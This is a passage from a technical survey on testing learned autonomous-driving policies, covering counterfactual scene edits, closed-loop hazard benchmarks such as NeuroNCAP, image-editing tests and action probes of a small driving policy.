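Sharaf ran the trained and untrained policies side by side. The untrained one drove through the parked car at 19.3 m/s, so training clearly made a difference. That difference doesn't show that the trained policy responded to the car, because a policy that had learned only to hold the target speed would have slowed from 20.2 to 10 m/s on any road.

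That slowing can be misleading because the reward's safe speed is 10 m/s even without the parked car. With the car 75 m ahead, the safe speed stays at 10 m/s until the gap falls to about 24 m, after 51 m of driving. Braking fully to 10 m/s takes only about 39 m. A policy that followed the safe speed as closely as its brakes allowed would therefore lose half its speed in the first 3.8 seconds whether or not the car was there, so only braking below 10 m/s would be a response to the car.

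The final policy stopped, so it was not merely holding 10 m/s. But a policy that had learned to stop on every road would also have passed. Running the same scene without the parked car would test this possibility, which is worth ruling out because every episode in the final training run contained a hazard. Sharaf's test with a slow vehicle is indirect evidence against it, because the policy settled at roughly that vehicle's speed instead of stopping.

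Ma and colleagues retrained LatentDriver on safe manoeuvres from their edited scenes and compared it with a control that had the same amount of extra training on ordinary recordings only. The collision rate was 23.7 percent for the retrained planner and 78.4 percent for the control. To check whether the retrained planner had merely become slower, they also ran both without the hazard. It covered only 58.4 m in eight seconds, compared with 71.1 m for the control. They then looked only at tests in which the retrained planner had travelled at least as far as the control without the hazard. The collision rates in those tests were 42.0 percent for the retrained planner and 77.1 percent for the control, so slower driving explains some of the improvement but not all of it.

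Comparing average scores on ordinary and edited scenes is weaker evidence if the edited scenes were not made from the ordinary ones. PDM scored 92 on a standard set of ordinary scenes and 42 on the 80 edited scenes of Hallgarten and colleagues. A planner that gets stuck behind an obstacle also scores zero on the edited scenes, and PDM cannot change lanes by design. It scored zero at accident sites even though, in the example they show, it stopped safely before the wreck. The drop in score therefore reflects more than a failure to react. Zeng and colleagues tested learned planners on edited scenes and on their originals, and the planners failed more often on the edited ones.

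Another useful control is to move the object out of the vehicle's path. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) tested a planner that had learned to steer around construction sites in the CARLA simulator. When they moved the site to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved, although its own lane was clear. When they left the warning sign in the planner's lane but removed the cones behind it, the planner did not react. A test with only the original construction site would not have revealed that the planner had learned to respond to cones rather than to obstacles in general.

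### ChauffeurNet and the parked car

In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale of Waymo trained a network to imitate about 60 days of human driving. Its input was a set of top-down drawings of the road, with other vehicles as boxes, so they inserted and removed vehicles by adding and deleting boxes.

ChauffeurNet compared five versions of its driving policy. The first only imitated the recordings. The second also trained on drives artificially pushed off course, and the third added penalties for collisions and leaving the road. The fourth kept those penalties but gave imitation less weight. The fifth, the full model, instead ignored the imitation objective in a random half of the training examples, leaving only the penalties to guide it on those examples.

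For the parked-car test, Bansal and colleagues placed a vehicle on the right shoulder of a two-way street. They used four locations and five starting speeds for the ego vehicle, for a total of 20 scenarios. The full model collided in two of the 20 scenarios, while every other version collided in about half. The first version also sometimes got stuck behind the parked car. Bansal and colleagues caution that the collision rate is not an absolute measure, because at the highest speeds there was not enough time to steer around the car. They did not have a way to check which collisions were avoidable. The comparison between versions is still fair, since all five faced the same scenarios.

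The ranking did not hold for every hazard. In another 20 scenarios, the ego vehicle came up behind a slower car. In the hardest of these, the fourth version did better than the full model, which twice grazed the edge of the road while trying to overtake.

In an open-loop test on 10,000 recorded examples, the imitation-only version predicted the human driver's path more accurately than the full model did, although it drove far worse in closed loop.

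Bansal and colleagues also removed objects to find out what the full model was responding to. They ran 20 scenarios with and without stop signs, and another 20 with and without other vehicles. The model behaved correctly in all of them. Waymo's *Learning to Drive*, a blog post about the project, shows the model stopping fully at a stop sign, but not after the sign is removed.

Removing objects from a scene is a good test for the causal confusion that de Haan and colleagues studied. Bansal and colleagues hid the car's past motion in half of the training examples so that the network would not learn to stop only when it was already slowing down. The removal tests suggest that this worked for stop signs and stopped vehicles. But the model still hit the parked car twice, so it doesn't always react well enough.

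### Varying other drivers before the policy acts

Editing a scene can also help decide whether a policy should be in control at a given moment. Hart and Knoll (2020), in *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, trained a policy to merge onto a simulated highway. After 250,000 episodes, it still collided in 48 percent of cases and reached its goal in 32 percent.

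Before the policy acts, a safety check simulates one second into the future. In each simulation, one nearby vehicle ignores everyone else and accelerates at −2, 0 or +2 m/s². With four nearby vehicles, this makes 12 simulated futures. If the share that end in a collision is above a threshold, a rule-based driver takes over. With the threshold at zero, a single collision among the 12 blocks the policy.

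At that setting, the learned policy was in control 76 percent of the time. The ego vehicle reached its goal in 99.8 percent of cases and never collided. Hart and Knoll tested each threshold on 250 episodes, so by the 3/n rule the true collision rate could be as high as 1.2 percent. These results are for the policy and the rule-based driver together. The policy itself was no better than before, but the check kept it from acting where it was likely to crash.

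Hart and Knoll do not compare their method with a check that leaves the other drivers' behaviour unchanged, so it is unclear how much altering that behaviour contributed. Much of the benefit may come from simply simulating the policy one second ahead, because in that time an acceleration of 2 m/s² moves a vehicle only 1 m from where it would have been at constant speed.

The same simulations also show whether the policy responds to particular vehicles. Hart and Knoll measure how far the ego vehicle's path shifts when another driver behaves differently. If the vehicle ahead brakes hard and the path doesn't change, the policy may be ignoring that vehicle, even if no collision occurs within the second.

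## Adding and removing hazards in camera images

Sharaf added a parked car by changing a few numbers, and Bansal and colleagues added one by drawing a box. Neither method works for an end-to-end planner, a single network that turns camera images into a planned path. The hazard has to appear in the images at the right size and in the right place, and every camera that covers the spot has to show the same object. In closed loop, the hazard also has to look larger by the right amount as the ego vehicle approaches. If the hazard is poorly rendered, the planner may crash only because it did not recognise the object.

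### How testers edit the images

In neural rendering, a network learns the three-dimensional shape and colour of a scene from the recording of one drive. Software can then compute what a camera would record from a new position. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) uses a renderer that stores each vehicle as a separate object, so a tester can move, add or delete one. The renderer can also produce new images at every step, so the planner can drive in closed loop. It can't handle objects that change shape, such as pedestrians, and very close objects have visible flaws.

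A newer method, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs, which is faster to render. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) took about an hour to reconstruct each scene this way, then about three minutes to produce each edited version. A second network, which repairs flaws in the images, took up most of those three minutes.

Inpainting deletes an object from an image and fills the hole with plausible background. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use it to remove pedestrians. One network outlines the person and another fills in the road behind. The researchers edit only the front camera's images, so they discard frames in which the pedestrian also appears in another view.

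Instruction-driven editors alter a photograph to match a written request, such as to put a pedestrian in the road. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses one to add hazards, such as a collapsed road surface, that a renderer could not take from the recording. The editor does not guarantee that two cameras will show the same object, so a model that reads images and text checks the results afterwards.

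Inpainting and instruction-driven editing change recorded frames. Once the ego vehicle leaves the recorded path, there are no frames to edit, so tests based on these methods are usually open loop.

### A braking rule against two planners

NeuroNCAP takes its scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. Ljungbergh and colleagues selected 14 drives from nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, and added another vehicle on a collision course with the ego vehicle. The added vehicle is stationary in the ego vehicle's lane, approaches head-on or crosses from the side. If the ego vehicle holds its speed and steering, the two collide after about four seconds.

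At each step, the renderer produces the camera images and the planner proposes a path. A controller converts the path into steering and acceleration, and a simple vehicle model moves the car. Each scenario runs 100 times, with small random changes to the other vehicle's position, heading and speed. A run without a collision scores 5 points. Otherwise,

score = 4 · max(0, 1 − impact speed / impact speed without any reaction)

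so a planner that halves the impact speed gets 2 points.

Ljungbergh and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD, two leading end-to-end planners from 2023. UniAD normally finishes with a collision-avoidance step, in which a solver shifts the points of the planned path away from places where the network expects other road users. They ran UniAD with and without this step and built a similar one for VAD. For comparison, they wrote a simple rule that holds the current speed but brakes if the planner's own detections include an object less than two seconds ahead and within 2 m to either side.

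| What controls the car | Collisions, stationary car | Collisions, oncoming car | Collisions, crossing car |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD without the avoidance step | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD with the avoidance step | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| VAD without an avoidance step | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| VAD with an avoidance step | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
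| Braking rule with VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |

The result is clearest for the stationary car. The braking rule stopped in time in 90.4 percent of runs, so in those runs UniAD could detect the car from the images, and there was enough room to brake. In the same scenes, with the same controller and vehicle model, UniAD without its avoidance step hit the car in 87.8 percent of runs. Most of those crashes must therefore come from what happens between detecting the car and choosing a path.

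That still locates the fault only roughly. UniAD's planning layers take internal features of the same network as input, not the finished list of detections, and the information about the car may be hard to use in that form. In Sharaf's seventh failure, the policy similarly received the gap as input but had not learned to use it.

The rule cannot locate the fault in the other two scenarios, because braking does not avoid an oncoming car and a crossing car enters the rule's narrow corridor too late. The evidence for these scenarios comes from detection rates. At distances of 5 to 25 m, UniAD detected oncoming and crossing vehicles 83 to 97 percent of the time. VAD detected crossing vehicles 15 to 25 m away only 64 percent of the time, partly because it covers 15 m to each side. Missed detections may therefore explain some of VAD's crashes.

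Poor rendering is the obvious alternative explanation. To test it, Ljungbergh and colleagues gave both planners real and rendered images of the original drives. With rendered images, UniAD's average distance from the human path over three seconds rose from 1.16 to 1.24 m, and its detection score hardly changed, from 0.490 to 0.489. VAD's detection score fell further, from 0.449 to 0.413. This test used scenes without an inserted vehicle, but the detection rates above cover the edited scenes, and the braking rule would be unlikely to succeed if the inserted car were unrecognisable.

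The avoidance step helped much more with stationary cars than with moving ones. It adjusts each point of the path separately, and in some runs it pushed the points to the wrong side, so the ego vehicle steered into the other car and accelerated just before impact.

Braking is also easier in NeuroNCAP than on a real road, because the test removes all other moving vehicles and so nobody is following. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) added a braking rule to a learned planner in another closed-loop simulator, AlpaSim. Without the rule, the planner caused a collision in 35 of 150 scenes. With the rule, the planner still caused a collision in 9 of those 35 scenes, 9 got full marks, and in 11 another vehicle hit the ego vehicle from behind. The rule also caused collisions in 3 of the 65 scenes that had previously got full marks. The 9.6 percent in NeuroNCAP is good evidence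 about UniAD, but it doesn't show that a braking rule is a good planner.

### Newer planners on the same test

Newer planners do better on NeuroNCAP, but they still crash often. The table gives collision rates averaged over the three scenario types. The last column shows the rate after further training on generated hazards, each paired with a safe path. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) tested SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) tested its own planner, which combines images with a language model.

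| Planner | Tested by | Collision rate | After training on hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD with avoidance step | Ljungbergh and colleagues | 68.7% | – |
| UniAD | Theocharous and colleagues | 66.7% | 65.2% |
| Reasoning-VLA | *Reasoning-VLA* | 59.4% | – |
| SparseDrive | Theocharous and colleagues | 52.7% | 28.2% |
| VAD with avoidance step | Ljungbergh and colleagues | 50.7% | – |
| DiffusionDrive | Seyam and colleagues | 37.5% | 19.2% |
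| SparseDrive | Seyam and colleagues | 28.0% | 12.2% |

SparseDrive appears twice, at 52.7 and 28.0 percent, although both teams started from the released model. Neither chance nor averaging can explain the gap, since Theocharous and colleagues ran each model 2,000 times and both figures weight the three scenario types equally. The gap is largest for stationary cars, where Theocharous and colleagues recorded a collision in 56.3 percent of runs and Seyam and colleagues recorded an average score of 4.9 out of 5, which is possible only with very few collisions. A safety step that was active in only one of the two set-ups could have this effect, as UniAD's results show, but the cause is unclear, and until it is known, small differences between planners in the table mean little.

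In *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025), Bartoccioni, Ramzi and colleagues trained planners of three sizes on top of a video-prediction network. Larger models and more data improved open-loop scores but did not consistently improve safety in closed loop. The planner still achieved the best result at the time in NeuroNCAP's oncoming scenarios.

Seyam and colleagues also checked whether their planners had detected the vehicles they hit. The researchers counted a vehicle as detected if it appeared in at least half of the planner's detections while it was 5 to 35 m away. By that measure, DiffusionDrive had detected the vehicle in 95.9 percent of its collisions, and SparseDrive in 95.8 percent. With a stricter threshold of 70 percent, the figures are 89.3 and 92.5 percent.

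Their training experiment is stronger evidence of a planning fault. They generated 50 hazards for each planner and retrained only layers in the path-planning part of the network, leaving detection unchanged. This roughly halved both planners' collision rates. Hazards designed against one planner helped the other less. DiffusionDrive's rate fell by 18.3 points after training on its own hazards, but by only 6.7 points after training on SparseDrive's.

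After UniAD was retrained on the hazards of Theocharous and colleagues, its average open-loop distance from the safe path after three seconds fell from 16.8 m to 2.0 m in 20 new hazard scenes, but its closed-loop collision rate fell by only 1.5 percentage points. SparseDrive moved slightly further from the safe path in the open-loop test, but its closed-loop collision rate fell by almost half. A developer who relied on the open-loop distance would have wrongly concluded that retraining helped UniAD more than SparseDrive.

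### Removing a pedestrian and changing the light

The Check-Up, the test that Yang and colleagues propose in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, needs no renderer. It gives a policy three versions of a recorded frame with a pedestrian near the ego vehicle's path: the original, one without the pedestrian, and one that is darker and bluer, with added noise, to resemble night. The policy plans a path for the next 2.5 seconds from each. The distance between two paths X and Y is the average distance between their positions at the same moments:

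D(X, Y) = average over t of |X(t) − Y(t)|

F = D(original, pedestrian removed)

I = D(original, lighting changed)

F measures how far the pedestrian moves the plan, and I how far the lighting does. Suppose a pedestrian is standing 9.5 m ahead and a policy plans to drive straight on at a constant speed:

| Image | Planned speed | Distance after 2.5 s | Average distance from the original plan |
|---|---|---|---|
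| Original | 2 m/s | 5 m | – |
| Pedestrian removed | 3 m/s | 7.5 m | F = 1.25 m |
| Lighting changed | 4 m/s | 10 m | I = 2.5 m |

This policy slows down for the pedestrian, but the lighting moves its plan twice as far. F alone also doesn't measure whether a reaction was sensible. If the policy had planned 1 m/s without the pedestrian, F would still be 1.25 m, even though adding the pedestrian would have made the policy drive faster.

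Yang and colleagues therefore count a response as genuine avoidance only if F is at least 0.5 m and the average clearance to the pedestrian grows by at least 0.5 m. If a plan for the changed lighting exists, F must also exceed I. The policy in the example meets the first two conditions but fails the third.

The tests covered six released policies. LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 plan from a top-down representation of the road, while SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 build on language models that also process images. The main test used 246 scenes from Singapore in NavSim. A simple count is misleading because the recorded car was standing still in most of these scenes. A waiting car doesn't need to change its plan when a pedestrian is removed, so a small F is usually correct.

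To get round this, they ran every scene twice more, telling the policy that the car was travelling at 4 or 8 m/s. With six policies and three speeds, this made 4,428 cases. They kept the 787 in which the plan made without the pedestrian came within 1 m of where the pedestrian went. Only 15 of these (1.9 percent) were genuine avoidance. Across all 787, the median change in clearance was at most 0.03 m for every policy. The count of 15 is, if anything, too high, because the runs at 4 and 8 m/s had no changed-lighting plans and so no third condition.

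The substitute speeds contradict the images, which still come from a standing car. For a policy such as AutoVLA, which uses four frames from each camera, this unnatural input might suppress a reaction that the policy would show on the road. At the recorded speeds, one of the 53 cases that called for a reaction showed genuine avoidance. That is also 1.9 percent, but a single case is too few to tell whether the substitute speeds suppress reactions.

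Open-loop scoring further limits what the result shows, because a policy replans many times a second and may still brake even if its first plan doesn't include braking. At 8 m/s, a car braking at 4 m/s² stops in 8 m. If the pedestrian is 18 m away, the policy can wait about another second and still stop in time. The test shows that the pedestrian hardly affected the plan at that moment, but it doesn't show that the car would have hit anyone. In closed-loop tests, Seyam and colleagues found that a different version of DiffusionDrive hit stationary cars in only 6.8 percent of runs, although it crashed in more than half of the runs with an oncoming car.

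Human drivers reacted far more in similar situations. On a separate set of nuScenes frames, Yang and colleagues scored how much safer the plan becomes when the pedestrian is visible, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score combines four measures of safety, including clearance and whether the path hits the pedestrian. The six policies scored between 0.00 and 0.10. When the human driver's path replaced the policy's plan, the score was 0.57. The human path also differs from the policy's for other reasons, so the pedestrian accounts for only part of the gap, but some reaction was probably needed.

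### Did the edits work?

Removing a pedestrian is a useful test only if the pedestrian is really gone. To check this, Yang and colleagues ran an object detector separate from the policies. It found the pedestrian in every original image, in 8.5 percent of images after removal and in 89.9 percent after the lighting change. They also pasted the same kind of filled-in patch onto empty road to measure how far the patch itself moves a plan. It moved the plan 5 to 17 percent as far as removing a pedestrian did. Flaws in the patch would normally make F larger, so they can't explain why it was small.

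On the nuScenes frames, the average F was 0.23 to 0.47 times the average I, depending on the policy. Edits that failed to remove the pedestrian could lower this ratio. When Yang and colleagues kept only the edits that the detector confirmed, the ratio rose to between 0.30 and 0.64, so lighting still moved every policy's plan further than the pedestrian did.

Three policies planned higher speeds in the darkened images, DiffusionDrive by 37 percent, SimLingo by 16 percent and LTF by 12 percent, and their paths passed 0.24 to 0.47 m closer to the pedestrian. A large I would be harmless if it came from slowing down in the dark, as a sensible driver might. DiffusionDriveV2 did slow down, by 8 percent. It is the only one of the six policies that also uses lidar, which the lighting edit does not change.

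The comparison is somewhat unequal because the lighting edit changes the whole image, while the removal changes only a small part of it. *SparseWAM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same imbalance in the networks that turn images into features for a planner. The study used an instruction-driven editor to remove the car ahead, insert a pedestrian, or change the scene to night or rain, with 400 image pairs for each edit. In DINOv2, a widely used image network, the two hazard edits moved the features only 0.43 times as far as the lighting and weather edits. For a small set of features trained for planning, the ratio was 1.41. A planner could learn to ignore the part of the features that depends on lighting, but the result suggests that sensitivity to lighting may begin in general-purpose image networks and that training for the driving task can reduce it.

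### Policies that look safe because they plan short paths

The Check-Up also shows why a low collision count can mislead in camera-based driving. For an input speed of 8 m/s, the table shows how far each policy plans to drive and how often its plan hits the pedestrian. For the last column, Yang and colleagues gave the policy the image without the pedestrian and checked its plan against the pedestrian's actual position.

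| Policy | Planned distance relative to the human driver | Collisions, pedestrian visible | Collisions, pedestrian removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.13 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 40.5% | 36.6% |

DiffusionDrive has a lower collision rate than AutoVLA, 7.6 percent versus 32.1 percent, but most of its apparent safety comes from planning half the distance that the human drove. Its path usually ends before it reaches the pedestrian, so even with the pedestrian removed from the image, its collision rate rises only to 9.2 percent. Sharaf's policy that slowed to 9 m/s and let the time run out kept its collision rate low in a similar way. If a developer later trained DiffusionDrive to make better progress, it could start hitting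 pedestrians even if its response to them hadn't changed.

Planned distance only partly explains how often a model's plans hit the pedestrian. AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 plan to drive about as far as the human driver, yet AutoVLA's plans hit the pedestrian almost three times as often. SimLingo, which trained only in the CARLA simulator, has the longest plans and the most collisions. It is also the clearest example of a model whose plans move without avoiding the pedestrian. When its plan moved substantially in NavSim, it moved towards the pedestrian 32 times and away 13 times. SimLingo's unfamiliarity with real images probably explains part of this.

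The usual open-loop score, the average distance from the human path, could not have revealed these differences, because removing the pedestrian changed it by at most 0.07 m for each policy. NavSim's overall score did not reveal them either. AutoVLA ranked first of the six policies across all 783 Singapore scenes but fifth on the 246 with a pedestrian nearby.

The number of frames a tester needs depends on the question. Yang and colleagues estimate that 14 are enough to show that lighting affects each of these policies more than the pedestrian does. Showing that a policy responds to hazards at all takes 57 to 1,326 frames, because few frames contain a situation that calls for a response. The exception is SimLingo, whose measured response was zero, so no practical number of frames would show that it responds.

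### Adding hazards with written instructions

ExceptionDrive instead adds hazards to ordinary scenes. Luo and colleagues defined 21 tasks in six groups: sudden emergence, a blocked lane, a narrow gap, a signal or rule conflict, an intersection conflict and a damaged road surface. They paired each task with each of 850 nuScenes scenes, which gave 17,850 combinations. A model that processes images and text judged 3,446 of them suitable, for example because the road had room for the hazard. An image editor then inserted the hazards, and a reviewing model approved 3,181 image pairs. People checked 168 of these pairs and accepted 163.

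The recorded human path is not a valid reference for scoring planners on these images. The driver went straight through the place where the hazard now is, so a planner that copied the driver perfectly would get the best score for driving into a collapsed road. Training on that path may not help either. Seyam and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive on generated hazards labelled with the recorded path, which doesn't react to them, and its collision rate on NeuroNCAP was 38.8 percent, no better than before. SparseDrive did improve on data made the same way, so the effect depends on the planner.

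Several responses to a hazard may be acceptable, such as stopping, yielding or driving around it, so Luo and colleagues mark the hazard as a region on the ground and check whether the vehicle's outline enters it at any point along the planned path. A second score also rewards clearance. A path that enters the region gets 0, and any other path gets its distance from the region divided by the required distance, capped at 1. If a task requires 2 m of clearance, a path that passes 1 m from the region gets 0.5.

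| Planner | Paths that enter the hazard region | Clearance score | Average change in the path after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1% | 21.0% | 1.57 m |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9% | 19.6% | 2.20 m |
| LightEMMA | 79.5% | 18.7% | 1.68 m |
| VAD | 80.3% | 13.9% | 1.68 m |
| AutoVLA | 81.9% | 10.4% | 1.97 m |
| OmniDrive | 83.4% | 9.5% | 1.40 m |
| DrivoR | 92.1% | 4.9% | 1.25 m |

All seven planners changed their paths after the edit, but all seven still entered the hazard region in most cases. Impromptu VLA's paths moved furthest but were not the safest. The Check-Up also distinguishes between changing a path and avoiding the hazard.

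The table would be much easier to interpret if it also showed how often the planner's path for the unedited image crosses the same region. Luo and colleagues use the unedited paths only to measure how far the path moved, and their main results give no intrusion rate for them. An intrusion rate of 80 percent would mean that a planner avoided some of the hazards if its original paths crossed the region in 98 percent of cases, but it would be consistent with no useful reaction if they crossed it in 80 percent. Luo and colleagues already have both paths for every pair, so they could calculate the missing rate without running the planners again.

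It is also unclear how many of the hazards a planner could have avoided. The screening covers road layout, space and visibility, but Luo and colleagues do not describe checking whether the ego vehicle was moving slowly enough to stop in time. The intrusion rates also do not distinguish hazards the planner failed to recognise from those it recognised but drove into. There is some evidence that the images contain enough information to choose an acceptable response. A general-purpose model, given five strategies such as stopping or slowing down, chose an acceptable one in 51.9 percent of cases. When a second model first described the hazard from the same images, the figure rose to 70.7 percent.

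ExceptionDrive compares an edited image with an untouched photograph, so editing flaws may account for part of the 1.25 to 2.20 m shifts in the path. *Composing Driving Worlds through Disentangled Control for Adversarial Scenario Generation* used a better control for its own video generator. It ran an open-loop planner called Epona on the real video, on a regenerated version with the same content, and on edited versions. The share of paths with a collision within three seconds was 0.76 percent on the real video and 1.32 percent on the regenerated video. It rose to 5.28 percent when the edit changed the positions or movements of other road users, and to 1.64 percent when it changed their appearance. Regeneration therefore accounts for about 0.6 percentage points of the 4.5-point increase from the real video to the video with rearranged traffic.

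## Querying the policy with constructed observations

An action probe gives a policy a constructed observation and records the action it selects, without running the simulator. Sharaf's policy receives only seven numbers, so a tester can write the observation directly. For a planner that uses cameras, the tester has to edit images and check that the edits worked. A probe exposed the last failure on Sharaf's list, in which the policy had learned to accelerate through an obstacle.

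### Building a probe

The tester fixes heading and elapsed time, which are not under study, and varies speed, gap and closing speed over a grid. For a car travelling at 9 m/s, 20 m behind a parked car, the inputs are 0.9 for speed, −0.1 for speed error, 0.25 for gap and 0.9 for closing speed. The network returns a probability for each of its three actions. Ten speeds, 16 gaps and five lead-vehicle speeds give 800 observations, which a network this small can process almost instantly.

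The tester then compares the probabilities with what a sound controller would do, using two standards. The first is the safe speed in the reward function, which shows whether the policy learned the rewarded behavior. The second is the stopping-distance check for inserted hazards, which does not depend on the reward.

*BXRL* turns such readings into a single number, the average probability of an action over a fixed set of observations. It measures tailgating as the average of 1 − P(brake) over observations in which another vehicle is close ahead. The policy doesn't have to drive to be measured, so a developer can calculate this number for every saved version and see when a habit appeared. *BXRL* does this for collisions on a simulated highway, using six hand-picked observations in which the agent had steered or accelerated into a crash.

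### Sharaf's probe table

*Multi-Agent RL for Autonomous Driving in Waymax* gives the final policy's action probabilities for six observations. The last two columns, calculated from Sharaf's reward formula, show the safe speed and the action that brings the car closest to that speed at the next step.

| Speed | Gap | Closing speed | P(brake) | P(hold) | P(accelerate) | v_safe | Best match to v_safe |
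|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 80 m (clear road) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 10.0 m/s | Hold |
| 10 m/s | 30 m | 10 m/s | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 10.0 m/s | Hold |
| 9 m/s | 20 m | 9 m/s | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 8.7 m/s | Brake |
| 6 m/s | 12 m | 6 m/s | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.2 m/s | Brake |
| 3 m/s | 9 m | 3 m/s | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 3.0 m/s | Brake |
| 1 m/s | 9 m | 1 m/s | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 3.0 m/s | Accelerate |

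The policy responds to what is ahead. At 10 m/s, its probability of braking is 0.01 on a clear road and 0.91 with a parked car 30 m away. At 9 and 6 m/s, the car is slightly too fast for the gap, and the policy correctly brakes.

With the parked car 30 m away, the policy brakes earlier than the reward requires. The safe speed stays at 10 m/s until the gap falls to about 24 m, 0.6 seconds later, and full braking from 10 m/s needs only 12.5 m. Training may explain the early braking. The ego vehicle starts at 20.2 m/s, so if a stationary hazard starts less than about 68 m ahead, the vehicle is still above 10 m/s at a gap of 30 m even if it brakes fully from the first step. Braking at that gap was therefore often correct in training, although the policy also observes its speed and could have learned to distinguish these cases.

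At 1 m/s and a gap of 9 m, the policy mostly holds its speed, although the safe speed is 3 m/s. It receives about 11 of the 20 points for that step. The policy was also cautious in the full drive, where it stopped 10.9 m behind the parked car. The safe speed at that distance is 4.5 m/s, and a stationary car earns less than 4 points per step. The policy draws its actions at random and accelerates about one time in five in this part of the table, so keeping some distance from the car to avoid a 200-point penalty may be worth the lost reward.

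Two rows look worse on closer inspection. At 3 m/s and 9 m, the car is exactly at the safe speed, but the safe speed is falling, and matching it takes 3 m/s² of braking. The probabilities in the table give an average of only 1.3 m/s². On a clear road at the target speed, a situation that never occurred in training, the policy accelerates with probability 0.84, whereas a cruise controller should hold its speed. If the action probabilities stayed the same, the car would be about 1.6 m/s too fast after one second.

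### Flat and inverted responses

Earlier versions of the policy gave flat or inverted responses to the gap at the same six observations. In a flat response, the probability of braking stays about the same as the gap shrinks, so the policy would be about as likely to brake for a parked car as on an open road. In an inverted response, braking becomes less likely as the obstacle gets closer.

Neither pattern identifies the cause, which could be a missing input, an input that never varied in training, or a faulty reward. But the probe immediately reveals the wrong response, before anyone builds a test scene, and shows the speeds and gaps at which it occurs.

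Sharaf's six rows cannot show which input the policy responds to, because every obstacle in them is stationary and the closing speed always equals the ego vehicle's speed. Adding a row with a vehicle 30 m ahead, travelling at the ego vehicle's speed of 10 m/s, would make the closing speed 0, as on a clear road. Any difference in braking between that row and a clear road could then come only from the gap. A sound controller would hold its speed in this case.

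### Observations that cannot occur

A tester can construct observations that no drive could produce. For a car travelling at 1 m/s to have a closing speed of 10 m/s, the vehicle ahead would have to be reversing towards it at 9 m/s. A gap input of 1 means there is no vehicle ahead, so it cannot occur with a closing speed above 0. Choosing the lead vehicle's speed and calculating the closing speed from it prevents the first mistake. The speed and the speed error also have to agree, because they have always agreed in the observations the policy has received.

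Elapsed time is harder to handle because no single value suits the whole table, and Sharaf does not say which value the probe used. A car starting at 20.2 m/s needs at least 4.8 of the episode's eight seconds to slow to 1 m/s. But in training, a car could be travelling at 10 m/s, 30 m from a stationary hazard, only during about the first 3.8 seconds, because the hazard started at most 80 m ahead. Whatever time the probe used, at least one of these two rows describes a situation that training never produced. *BXRL* points out that a policy can develop arbitrary preferences for observations it never visits.

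The preferred action can also depend on how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2017) describes a small task in which a car waits in a slow queue and earns a reward only if it reaches an exit before time runs out. Waiting moves the car forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking does so with probability 0.8 but causes a crash with probability 0.1. When the car is one place from the exit with one step left, overtaking is better (0.8 versus 0.5). With two steps left, waiting first is better, with a 0.90 chance of success versus 0.88 for overtaking first (assuming the car stays in place if it neither advances nor crashes). Pardo et al. trained a policy with PPO, including the remaining time as an input, and it learned to vary its overtaking in this way. Probing that policy at one fixed time would have revealed only part of the pattern.

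Even a realistic probe covers only one step. If the policy in the table kept moving at 1 m/s, it would hit the parked car after about four seconds. Whether it stops depends on what it does at gaps below 9 m, which the table does not cover. A policy can also choose the right action too late. In every row with an obstacle and a speed of 6 m/s or more, the policy favours braking, yet it clipped a car that merged 15 m ahead.

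### Partial-dependence plots

Statisticians use a related method for prediction models. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a chapter of an online book on interpreting such models, defines a curve that shows how the average prediction changes with one input. Applied to braking, the curve is

PD(gap) = (1/n) Σ P(brake | gap, other inputs from observation i)

To calculate the partial dependence of braking on the gap, the tester sets the gap to the same value in a set of recorded observations, averages the policy's probability of braking across them, and repeats this for other gaps. An action probe also varies the gap, but it keeps the other inputs fixed at one setting, so there is nothing to average.

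Averaging makes the result depend less on an arbitrary choice of speed or time, but it can hide faults. Suppose that as the gap shrinks, P(brake) rises from 0.1 to 0.9 at 10 m/s and falls from 0.9 to 0.1 at 2 m/s. If half the observations have each speed, the average is 0.5 at every gap, and the policy appears to ignore the gap. Plotting a separate curve for each speed would reveal both responses. According to the chapter, the curve shows cause and effect in the model but not necessarily in the world. If setting a smaller gap raises the probability of braking, the gap input influences the policy, but the car may still not stop in time.

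If the inputs are correlated, the average also includes impossible combinations, such as the chapter's example of a person who is 2 m tall and weighs less than 50 kg. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, recommends accumulated local effects for such cases. For a driving policy, the tester would take only observations recorded with a gap of, say, 28 to 32 m, compare the policy's outputs with the gap set to each end of that interval, and add up the differences over successive intervals. This avoids most unrealistic inputs, but it could not have found Sharaf's seventh failure using the training data, because the gap was at its maximum throughout that run and there were no smaller gaps to compare. To find out how a policy will respond to something absent from its training data, a tester has to go beyond the recorded observations and accept that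 some of the constructed ones may be unrealistic.

### Testing explanations by intervention

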